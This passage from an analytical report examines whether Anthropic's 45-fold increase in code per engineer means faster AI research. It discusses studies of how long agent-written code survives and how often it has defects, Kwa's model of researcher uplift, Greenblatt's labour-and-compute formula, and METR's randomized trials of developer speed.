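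The agents' code lasted at least as well as human code. Within two weeks, developers or agents had changed 9.6% of human lines, 12.0% of lines by Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, and 8.3% of lines by agents that people supervise more closely. By the end of the year, the shares were 34.5% for human code and 28.0% for all agents together. These percentages weight every pull request equally, whatever its length. If Anthropic's figure counts lines, it weights every line equally instead. Weighted that way, 23.4% of agents' lines and 30.1% of human lines had changed. This difference is not statistically significant, because a few huge pull requests dominate the totals, but it does not support the idea that agents' code is disposable.

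*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found a similar result for 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Agents' lines were 11% more likely than human lines to be changed or deleted at any given time after merging, with a confidence interval from 15% less likely to 45% more likely.

Such results depend on how researchers measure. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reanalysed their data in 88 ways, varying, for example, how they tracked lines that moved and what they counted as a change. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 analyses for Devin showed its code being changed sooner than human code. Only three did when they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. For the supervised agents, the choice of method altered the size of the difference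 but almost never its direction.

Rewriting is therefore a weak reason to discount the 45. People also rewrote their code in 2024, so rewriting lowers the multiple only if they now discard a larger share. Even at Devin's two-week rate, the share of code that survives would drop from 90.4% to 88.0%, which would lower the multiple to about 44. But very little of this evidence is about Claude. Only 31 of the 1,470 agent pull requests in *Will It Survive?* came from Claude Code, too few to support a conclusion. Code can also go unchanged because nobody uses it, so survival doesn't show that the code was worth writing.

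### Defects, security flaws and upkeep

Agents' code seems to need more repairs. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that fixed a fault in an earlier one within 30 days. At first they counted any later fix to the same file, which gave a rate of 22.9% for agents' merged pull requests. After they checked the content of each fix, partly by hand and partly with an AI judge, the rate fell to 4.5%. They then compared agents with people over the same months.

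The largest study of a single company comes from Google. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3.52 million code changes made between April 2025 and April 2026 and examines the C++ changes in detail. Google's tools record which characters AI produces as programmers work, so the researchers did not have to guess which code AI wrote.

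| What researchers compared | AI code | Human code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that needed a fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | Xia and Miller |
| Serious security warnings per line | 1.51 | 1 | Xia and Miller |
| Reviewers' objections that block a merge, per change | 1.92 | 1 | Tran and colleagues |
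| Failed builds | about 1.3 | 1 | Tran and colleagues |
| Changes undone after merging | about 0.9 | 1 | Tran and colleagues |

In the last four rows, human code is set to 1.

The extra review work at Google is partly due to the larger size of AI changes. The median AI change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human change, so reviewers raised fewer objections per line to AI code. The low rate of undone changes suggests that review and testing caught most serious faults before merging. Besides adding review work, AI code increased the demand on Google's computers. Over the year, the computing power used by functions that AI had mostly written grew about 5% more than that used by human-written functions, and their memory use grew about 8% more.

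The evidence on bug fixes is less firm than it looks in the table. To decide whether a change was a bug fix, Xia and Miller used rules based mainly on keywords in its description, with an AI model for unclear cases. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result depended on how they classified the changes. Keyword searches can cause large errors. In *Will It Survive?*, a search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched "Co-authored-by", a label that agents attach to their commits. This error raised the share of changes to agents' code that appeared to be for testing or security from the correct 3.9% to 29.7%.

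On any of these estimates, the difference per line or per pull request is modest. Repairs also inflate the count only slightly. Each fix counts as new output, and in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data the agent that made the fault wrote 69.6% of the fixes, but only about 4% of pull requests received a fix.

The volume of code matters far more. Suppose that Claude's code at Anthropic needs bug fixes as often as agents' code in Xia and Miller's projects, and that the company's 2024 code needed them as often as human code did. With 45 times as many lines, each engineer would be responsible for about 67 times as many lines in need of a fix as in 2024. In the open-source projects, people made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code. At Anthropic, that share would be over 30 times the engineers' old repair work, which is more than they could do. Either Claude's code at Anthropic has far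 fewer faults, or agents do nearly all the repairs, or much of the code gets so little use that nobody finds its faults.

Code also needs upkeep for as long as it is in use. In one quarter at 45 times the 2024 rate, an engineer adds as much code as in eleven years at the old rate. The count includes all of that code in the quarter it is added, but none of the later work of maintaining it. Xia and Miller found signs of that work building up. When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a repair were about 8% higher. This is a correlation, and projects that rely heavily on agents may differ in other ways.

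### What a visible count encourages

People tend to raise a number that others are watching, even when nobody tells them to. Xia and Miller complain that companies now justify coding agents by lines written, pull requests merged, the share of code from AI, and even "tokenmaxxing", which means using as much of an AI supplier's service as possible. An engineer can raise most of these numbers without getting more done. Becker and colleagues point out, for example, that she can split one pull request into several.

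Anthropic says it doesn't reward employees for lines of code, but a participant in the discussion of Kwa's note said they have a subtler incentive to produce it, because code contributions are easy to see, the company reports them publicly, and employees may come to treat them as a sign of progress. Kwa writes that researchers might also spend more time on code than its value justifies, partly because coding with AI can be fun. He expects this misallocation to grow as AI gets faster, whereas verbosity stays closer to a constant factor.

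There is no direct evidence of how much this has affected Anthropic's figure. But padding a line count took hours of typing in 2024 and only a short request to an agent in 2026, so the same incentive could now have a much larger effect on the count.

### Work that adds no lines

An engineer who spends a week finding out that customers don't need a feature saves the company the cost of building and maintaining it but adds nothing to the codebase. Designing a system is mostly talking, reading and planning, and a good design often leads to less code. Reviewing a colleague's change may prevent a serious fault, but the lines count as the colleague's. At an AI company, a researcher may change one number in a settings file, run an experiment for several days, and learn more than from thousands of new lines of code.

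Deleting code can count against an engineer. If she replaces 3,000 old lines with five that call a well-tested library, the company has less code to maintain, but her total is five if only added lines count and −2,995 if deletions are subtracted. AI agents may tend to write new code where a library call would do. At Google, AI-written C++ used the standard library, a set of ready-made functions, about 40% as often as human code did, and contained about twice as many loops.

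Some of these omissions may make the figure of 45 too low. If Claude helps researchers choose better experiments or abandon bad ideas sooner, they get more done, but the count doesn't include the gain. A count of code is a poor measure of such work, whether or not AI has improved it.

### How far the replies hold at 45-fold

The most important reply to these objections is that code can be worth having even if nobody would have written it before. A tool that saves a researcher ten minutes a day may well be worth a quarter of an hour of programming, even if it was not worth two days. Kwa uses this reasoning to set a minimum value for code that AI makes quick to write. If an engineer does a minor task 25 times as fast with AI, and prefers spending an hour on it to spending that hour writing important code by hand, the result must be worth at least as much to her as an hour of the important code.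 The minor task would have taken 25 hours by hand, so its result is worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of the important code she could have written by hand in that time. The minimum is higher if she could have used AI for the important code too, because she then gives up more by doing the minor task.

Even with this minimum, a 45-fold increase in code can mean a much smaller increase in value. Suppose an engineer still produces her 2024 amount of important code and all the rest is minor code worth 4% as much. The total value is then 1 + 44 × 0.04, or about 2.8 times the 2024 level. But an engineer who starts twenty agents with a few sentences may produce minor code 100 times as fast as by hand, which lowers the minimum to 1% and the total to about 1.4 times the 2024 level. Agents that work for hours without supervision make a 45-fold count possible, but they also make it rational to have them write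 code of very little value. The argument also assumes that engineers choose tasks for their value, not because they are fun or make the numbers look good.

A second reply is that merged code has passed some check. This is a good answer to the fear that the 45-fold increase consists of broken code, and the low rate of undone changes at Google supports it. But a test shows only that code works, not that anybody needed it. The patches that Mathai and colleagues shortened had all passed their tests before the surplus lines were removed. A merge also doesn't mean that a person looked at the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, and human reviewers can't keep up with a 45-fold increase. In Xia and Miller's data, agents' code needed more maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without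 review. If Anthropic's October count also includes scripts and experiments, some of the code may not have passed any check at all.

Kwa replies that verbosity can't explain continued growth once AI writes nearly all the code, and this also holds for the summer jump from 8 to 45. But the reply applies only to growth. The 45 is relative to 2024, when people mostly wrote the code by hand, so the discount for verbosity still applies to the full figure.

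The reply also doesn't cover code of little value, whose share can keep rising after AI writes all the code. For the 45-fold increase to represent no more than the 2.5-fold increase in useful code that Rush suggested for the spring, the count would have to overstate the increase by a factor of 18. Verbosity accounts for a factor of 1.83, which leaves a factor of almost ten, so about nine tenths of the code would have to be worthless. That much waste would be extraordinary in code that engineers chose to merge, though it is less far-fetched if the October count includes one-off scripts.

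### Stripping code to the fewest lines

A participant in the discussion of Kwa's note proposed a simple way to measure verbosity. An AI would delete as many lines as possible from a large sample of human code and a large sample of AI code, without changing what the code does, and the proportions left would then be compared. For example, if the human sample shrank to 90% of its length and the AI sample to 50%, AI would be using 1.8 times as many lines for the same function. Adjusted for that difference, a 45-fold increase in lines would become a 25-fold increase.

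Mathai and colleagues have come closest to running this test, though they had no human sample for comparison. Their program removes together all the edits an agent made between two test runs, then runs the tests again. If the tests still pass, the edits stay out. The program repeats this with the edits to each file, and finally with each single edit.

They also tried the simpler method of asking an AI to shorten the patches. It cut their length by between 2% and 13%, depending on which agent wrote the patch and what information the AI received. Between 3.8% and 44.9% of its attempts were invalid, for instance because the original fault came back or the patch got longer. Most of these attempts used Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, and a stronger model might do better. But if the AI missed much of the surplus, wordy code could look necessary, so the test would need a method more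 like the researchers' own.

The comparison would also need good tests of the code in both samples. If no test covers what happens when a file is missing, the program can delete the lines that handle a missing file and every test will still pass. If *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* is right about what AI leaves out, human code may contain more such lines. Human code would then shrink too much, and the comparison would understate AI's verbosity.

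Stripping code to its shortest form can't identify code of little value, because a shorter version of a useless tool is still useless. The participant therefore suggested separating production code from research code and having AI judges estimate how much of each is barely useful. Anthropic would not need to collect new data, because its version-control system should still hold the code its engineers merged in 2024.

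## Estimating research output from code output

Estimating research output from code output requires an account of how code combines with the rest of a researcher's work. Kwa published one in July 2026, when Anthropic's latest multiple for code per engineer was eight, and estimated that coding agents had made the company's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

His measure is researcher uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to do everything, including thinking, reading, writing and coding, to achieve without AI what they achieve with it. An uplift of 2.5 is more useful than having 2.5 times as many researchers, because a larger team loses time to coordination.

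METR published the piece on 8 July in *Notes*, a series it labels rough and speculative. Kwa says that some of his colleagues disagree with him, and that Claude has checked the mathematics but no person besides him has.

### A formula with two numbers

Kwa divides a researcher's work into writing code and everything else, such as planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. His simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to describe how two inputs produce one output:

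research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the amount of other work unchanged, research output rises by a factor of

U = M^β

where U is the researcher uplift. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

With β at one half, each doubling of code raises research output by about 41%, regardless of the starting amount. An eightfold increase in code is three doublings, so it multiplies research output by about 2.83.

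Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. The uplift is exactly 2 if AI researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, 2.3 if they spent 40%, and 3.5 if they spent 60%. Someone who thinks they spent less than a third can therefore put the uplift below 2 without disputing anything about the code itself.

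### Complements and substitutes

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa then lets this vary by using a more general function with one more parameter, the elasticity of substitution σ.

Code and other work are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. A researcher who gets the code for ten experiments instead of one still has to decide what to test and work out what the results mean. If she doesn't have more time for that, most of the extra code is wasted. Code and other work are substitutes if more of one can replace some of the other. For example, she could have agents build and compare twenty designs instead of thinking for a week about which is best.

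For perfect complements, like left and right shoes, σ is 0. It is above 1 for substitutes, and the Cobb-Douglas function is the case in between, where σ is exactly 1. For other values of σ, the uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where g is the coding speed-up, or how many times more code a person produces per hour spent coding with AI than without it.

Anthropic has published M but not g. However, M is the coding speed-up multiplied by the change in hours spent coding. Kwa assumes that researchers always divide their time in the way that produces the most research, which determines how their hours change. This gives a second equation:

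M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

For any chosen σ, the two equations have only two unknowns, g and U.

With σ at 0.5, code and other work are fairly strong complements. Once code becomes quick to write, other work limits the researcher's output, so she cuts her coding from 50% of her time to 17% and spends the time she saves on other work. She has to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code in a third of the hours, and her uplift is 2.75.

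With σ at 2, a researcher gains by using code in place of other work. She spends 83% of her time coding and writes 4.8 times as much code per hour, and her uplift is 2.91. That is almost the same as the other researcher's uplift, though the two spend their weeks very differently.

### Why eight is a convenient number

The two results are close because a higher σ has two opposite effects on the estimate. It means that more of the eightfold increase comes from more time spent coding and less from faster coding, which lowers the uplift. But it also raises the uplift by making the extra code worth more, because that code can stand in for other work.

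When σ is near 1, the lowering effect is proportional to the natural logarithm of M, and the raising effect to half the square of that logarithm. They cancel when the logarithm is 2, which makes M equal to e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's published multiple of 8 is close enough to this value that σ, the hardest number to measure, has little effect on the estimate. The uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for every σ between 0.5 and 2. Kwa calls this a "fun mathematical coincidence".

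A measured coding speed-up would be less informative than a count of code output. If researchers coded eight times as fast but their code output was unknown, the uplift could be 2.2 with σ at 0.5 or 4.5 with σ at 2. Kwa therefore prefers a count of output, which also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

The count also puts a lower limit on σ. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, even infinitely fast coding could only free the half of the week that researchers used to spend on it. They could then do twice as much other work and would need only twice as much code, so an eightfold increase would be impossible. With σ at 0.3, it would be possible only if researchers coded about 114 times as fast and spent 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds that implausible and takes 0.5 as the lowest reasonable value.

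### Low-stakes code, and an estimate of 2.5

In his first version, Kwa assumes that AI speeds up all code equally. He thinks it probably helps more with low-stakes code, which also tends to be worth less per line. In a second version, he separates the two kinds and gives high-stakes code the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code, so if researchers write low-stakes code 27 times as fast, they write high-stakes code three times as fast. He treats the two kinds as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

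The result depends on how much of their coding time researchers used to spend on low-stakes code.

| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speed-up on low-stakes code | Speed-up on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

Kwa rules out lower shares because they would require even larger speed-ups, and higher shares because researchers also spent a lot of coding time on reviews and large experiments.

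The formula in the appendix to his note has a small inconsistency. The weights that determine the value of the two kinds of code match the assumed time shares only when those shares are equal. With weights that always match, the uplift rises from about 2.4 at a 30% share to about 2.8 at 90%, and stays at about 2.5 for equal shares. The correction reverses the trend but barely affects the conclusion.

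Wordier code would have a larger effect, since dividing the eightfold figure by 1.83, METR's central estimate of verbosity, leaves a multiple of 4.4 and an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. But all these results assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift in the simplest version would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents is probably more than two and that 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate.

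His colleague Nate Rush agreed that an uplift of two was plausible but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of one number. In the early days of AI improving itself, Rush wrote, "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". He took the problems of wordy and nearly worthless code more seriously than Kwa did, and was more suspicious of how Anthropic defined the group of people it counted. Rush estimated a 2.5-fold real increase in code, for which the simplest formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

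Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure by a different method. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed that Anthropic's uplift with Mythos Preview was about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone, but stressed that he had little confidence in these numbers. They cover roughly the same period as the eightfold count.

Rush's objection is strong. The coincidence at e² protects the estimate only against a wrong σ. If the multiple is wrong, because the lines of code aren't comparable or the people aren't the same, the uplift will be wrong too.

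### The model at 45

The results for 45 below come from putting M = 45 into Kwa's two equations, with β still at one half. Kwa did not calculate them, because he wrote his note more than three months before the October filing.

| σ | Uplift at M = 8 | Uplift at M = 45 | Coding speed-up at M = 45 | Time spent coding at M = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 550 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 4.9 | 116 | 19% |
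| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 45 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 9.6 | 27 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 23 | 96% |

The highest uplift in the table is 6% above the lowest at M = 8, but more than three times the lowest at M = 45. The two effects of σ no longer cancel at the larger count, because the effect that raises uplift grows with the square of the logarithm of M, while the other grows only with the logarithm. We can therefore estimate uplift less precisely from the larger count than from the smaller one, although every value in the M = 45 column is higher.

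When σ is 0.5, other work limits the uplift to 4 however fast coding becomes, and a 45-fold increase in code brings it close to that limit. When σ is 2, the uplift has no limit and keeps rising with the amount of code.

Both ends of the table imply an implausible working week. With σ at 0.5, a researcher codes for 1.6 hours of a 40-hour week, and each of those hours yields as much code as almost fourteen weeks of full-time coding did before. With σ at 2, she codes for 38.4 hours and does all her planning, reading and meetings in the other 1.6. If Anthropic's researchers spend between 20% and 80% of their time coding, σ is between about 0.7 and 1.4, and the uplift is between 5 and 9.

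Kwa suggested measuring Anthropic's time shares to refine the estimate of σ. These measurements would hardly have changed the uplift for the eightfold figure, but they are the most useful thing Anthropic could add to the 45-fold figure. Anthropic would have to decide what counts as coding. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees had turned to "meta-work", such as monitoring their agents and building tools to keep track of them. Researchers may be near the bottom of the table if this counts as coding, and near the top if it counts as other work.

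Every row requires a coding speed-up that looks high compared with other estimates. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding can at most double their coding hours, so to produce 45 times as much code they must write at least 22.5 times as much per hour. In July, Kwa considered it reasonable to believe that the true speed-up was below 23. Amy Deng of METR (2026) estimated that seven METR employees saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 in their coding sessions in January 2026. Either Anthropic's engineers had passed these levels by the summer, or many of the 45 lines are not comparable with the one line from 2024.

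Discounting the count lowers the uplift and narrows its range, because it moves M back toward e². Dividing 45 by 1.83 to correct for verbosity gives an uplift between 3.5 and 7.1 for the same values of σ. Rush's two discounts together reduce the multiple to 15 and the uplift to between 3.2 and 4.7. The equations already account for some low-value code, because each additional line adds less than the one before, so only waste beyond that calls for a further discount.

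The version with two kinds of code looks more stable, but it fixes σ at 1 between code and other work, which leaves out the main source of uncertainty. With equal time shares, it gives an uplift of about 4.5 at M = 45, with low-stakes code about 300 times as fast and high-stakes code 6.7 times as fast.

### From researcher uplift to overall research speed-up

Even if everyone at an AI company worked twice as fast, its models would not improve twice as fast. Researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, which need computing power, and faster researchers don't make the chips faster. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt proposed a formula for this step:

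pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. The exponents add up to 1, so if researchers worked four times as fast and had four times the computing power for experiments, progress would be four times as fast. If only the researchers sped up, progress would be 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast.

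Companies also improve their models by using more computing power to train them. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, the overall research speed-up is

2/3 × U^0.55 + 1/3

and an uplift of 4 makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. To double it, the uplift has to be about 5.3. Kwa used the exponents but not the division into two thirds and one third. He therefore needed an uplift of only 3.5 for a doubling, and converted 2.83 into a speed-up of 1.77. With the training runs included, 2.83 gives about 1.5.

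Greenblatt is also unsure of the exponents, and thinks labour's could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, with computing power's making up the rest of 1. His formula and Kwa's together give these overall speed-ups for the 45-fold figure.

| σ | Researcher uplift | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
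| 2 | 12.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

A 45-fold increase in code is therefore compatible with a company progressing a third faster or four times as fast, even if none of the code is wordy or useless. It is also consistent with Anthropic's statement in the prospectus that it had not yet reached its threshold of doubled progress.

Others put the uplift needed for a doubling much higher. Greenblatt understands the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, to require an uplift of about 8. In the report that accompanied Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that a doubling would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. Its staff had reported a gain of about fourfold, which suggests an uplift of around 40. Greenblatt doubted this, and his own formula gives a speed-up of more than fivefold for an uplift of 40. He suspected that the fourfold gain mostly reflected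 employees' general impressions, not uplift in his sense.

The underlying dispute is whether labour and computing power are complements or substitutes. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They found the two to be highly substitutable in one version of their model and strongly complementary in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than in the industries economists usually study. But if the two are strong complements, Greenblatt's formula overstates what faster researchers can achieve with the chips they have.

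Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the pace of AI progress to the uplift in labour. She started from the finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. For AI to cause such a doubling, she reasoned, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has an exponent of one half, so the uplift must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or between 4 and 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes ever more labour. Cotra tentatively puts the uplift after several months of this at about 10.

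Most of the uplifts calculated from the 45-fold figure fall between 4 and 10, so the two methods agree, though a range from 3.7 to 12.2 would agree with almost any large uplift. The agreement also depends on what happened to computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. He calculates that if Anthropic did so, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. In that case, some of the progress that Cotra's method attributes to researchers came from additional chips, and the true uplift is lower.

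### The assumptions behind the chain

Getting from 45 times the code to an overall research speed-up requires all of the following to be at least roughly true:

- Anthropic counted the same kinds of code, from the same group of people, in both periods.
- A line of code from 2026 does as much, and does it as well, as a line from 2024.
- Researchers used to spend about half their time coding.
- They now divide their time in the way that produces the most research.
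- Code can replace other work to a known degree.
- AI helps with code and with nothing else.
- The average gain for engineers applies to research.
- Labour and computing power combine as in Greenblatt's formula, and AI speeds up only the labour.

The assumption that AI helps only with code is almost certainly false, but it makes the estimate too low. In the simplest version at M = 45, if AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 6.7 to 7.6.

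The weakest assumption is that a line of code is still worth as much as it was before, and the evidence on verbosity and low-value code gives more reason to doubt this at 45 than at eight. It is also doubtful that Anthropic counted in the same way, and a wider count could explain much of the summer jump.

It is also doubtful that researchers divide their time in the best way. Kwa infers the value of code partly from the fact that researchers chose to produce so much of it. A participant in the online discussion of his note pointed out that someone who is confident that code can't replace much other work could instead take the same count as evidence that researchers spend too much time on code. At M = 8, both readings were reasonable. At M = 45, a strongly complementary relationship between code and other work requires a 550-fold coding speed-up if researchers divide their time well, so anyone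 who believes in such a relationship has more reason to doubt that they do.

This part of the model fits even less well when agents run unattended. In Kwa's equations, another hour of coding takes an hour from a researcher's other work, but starting agents takes almost none of her time. The amount of code is then a poor guide to how much she values it or how much research she gets done.

It is also unclear how far the average gain for engineers applies to research. Kwa treats everyone as a researcher because Anthropic is a research company, but he notes that its research would speed up less if the gains were concentrated in other jobs.

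## Experiments that measure time saved

Kwa's model estimates a gain in speed from an amount of code. An experiment can measure that gain directly by timing people who do the same kind of work with different tools. METR has run three such experiments since early 2025. It abandoned its original design after the second because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and everyone in the third had access to it.

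### What random assignment adds

Anthropic's count compares its engineers in the summer of 2026 with its engineers in 2024. To measure AI's contribution, one would have to compare them with the same engineers in the same summer without AI, which nobody can observe. The company also grew and took on new projects in those two years, which could have changed how much code an engineer writes even without Claude.

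Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can also mislead, because the keenest users may already have been the most productive. Randomly assigning who gets the AI solves this problem, because the two groups are then alike on average in skill, ambition and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any difference too large to be chance must then come from the AI.

In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), the randomized and observational comparisons had different results. In March 2026 the company recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents, gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group for six months. It also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted agents on their own. These adopters produced more research than non-adopters, and an AI grader gave their work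 higher marks. After six months, the researchers randomly given Claude Code had started only 14% more empirical projects than the control group and had not submitted or posted more papers.

The experiment may understate how much an agent helps someone who uses it heavily. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group, so the groups differed much less in AI use than in access to Claude Code. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper.

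Random assignment doesn't help much if the outcome is a count of code. Becker and colleagues cite three earlier studies of developers at work, two of them randomised, which found that AI raised lines of code, commits or pull requests by 14% to 51%. Such increases could come from longer code or smaller pull requests. For their own trial, they had developers define each task before random assignment and then measured how long it took to finish, so writing more code for the same task didn't count as a gain.

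### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The trial ran from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took two hours on average. METR then simulated a coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

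Becker and colleagues measured the effect as the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

In one experiment, developers took an estimated 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw average times differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' advance estimates, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

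Developers worked 0.84 times as fast with AI as without it (1 divided by 1.19), a form that is easier to compare with other estimates. If the 47% increase in lines for the same estimated work was not due to chance, their lines per hour rose by about 24%, so a company that counted lines would have reported a gain even though progress on the tasks slowed by 16%.

METR's researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best, where an expert needs little help and the AI lacks knowledge that nobody has written down.

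Lack of skill with the tools isn't a good explanation for the slowdown. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, but those with Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Forbidden AI use isn't a good explanation either, since the researchers found only three cases in the 54 recordings they checked for it.

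The confidence interval reflects only chance variation among these developers and tasks, not how much the effect would differ for other people or projects. Becker and colleagues wrote that their result was consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Developers now have far stronger models, so the slowdown can't be used to estimate the speed of Anthropic's engineers in 2026. The study's more lasting finding is that the developers badly misjudged their own speed.

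### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would mean working at 1.25 times their normal speed. They were actually working at 0.84 times, so they overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

The developers were reasonably good at judging how long a task would take. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, and so did outsiders. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. On average, the economists expected AI to cut task time by 39%, and the machine learning experts expected 38%.

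It is unclear why people who had spent dozens of hours with the tools didn't notice. Some of the developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter. A developer also never sees how long the same task would have taken the other way.

This makes surveys hard to interpret. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answers implied that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the gain was so large. If these workers overestimated it by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in 2025, the true range would be about 0.9 to 1.3, from a small loss to a gain of about a third. This correction is only illustrative, because the survey asked about value rather than time, and people may judge AI's effect more accurately now that they have used it for longer.

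### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with the same design and newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones provided data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data did not reliably measure the effect of AI.

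METR (2026) still published the estimates, separately for returning and new developers. The last column of this table shows them converted into speeds.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
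| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later estimates point to a gain, but neither rules out a loss. Their biggest problem is that they leave out some developers and tasks. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so their absence makes the measured gain too small.

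Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has one task like his, which takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI, and nine others that take 2 hours either way. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, so AI makes him 1.9 times as fast. If he leaves out the one task he dreads, the other nine take 18 hours with or without AI, and the experiment shows no gain.

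The pay cut probably made both problems worse and so lowered the estimate further. METR paid developers $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second, which gave them less reason to put up with working without AI. Because pay and tools changed together, one can't attribute the whole difference between the two experiments' results to better AI.

Some developers didn't finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers tend to give up on the slowest of these tasks, the finished ones make work without AI look faster than it is, which again lowers the measured gain.

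Other errors could go in either direction. Developers running several agents found it hard to record their time because they often did unrelated work while an agent was running. Counting the whole wait as time spent on the agent's task makes AI look slower than it is, while counting only the minutes spent typing or reading may leave out the effort of switching back and forth, which makes AI look faster. Some developers also reported that the finished work differed in quality, so the time comparison understates the value of AI when its version has more tests and overstates it when the code is sloppier.

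Some developers said they now attempted different kinds of tasks, which suited agents. This change probably exaggerates the benefit, because they may save a great deal of time on these tasks without producing much more of value.

METR judged that the estimates were likely lower bounds and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it called the data only very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals and withheld tasks involved a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias somewhat. However, that minority includes the heaviest users of AI, who most closely resemble Anthropic's engineers.

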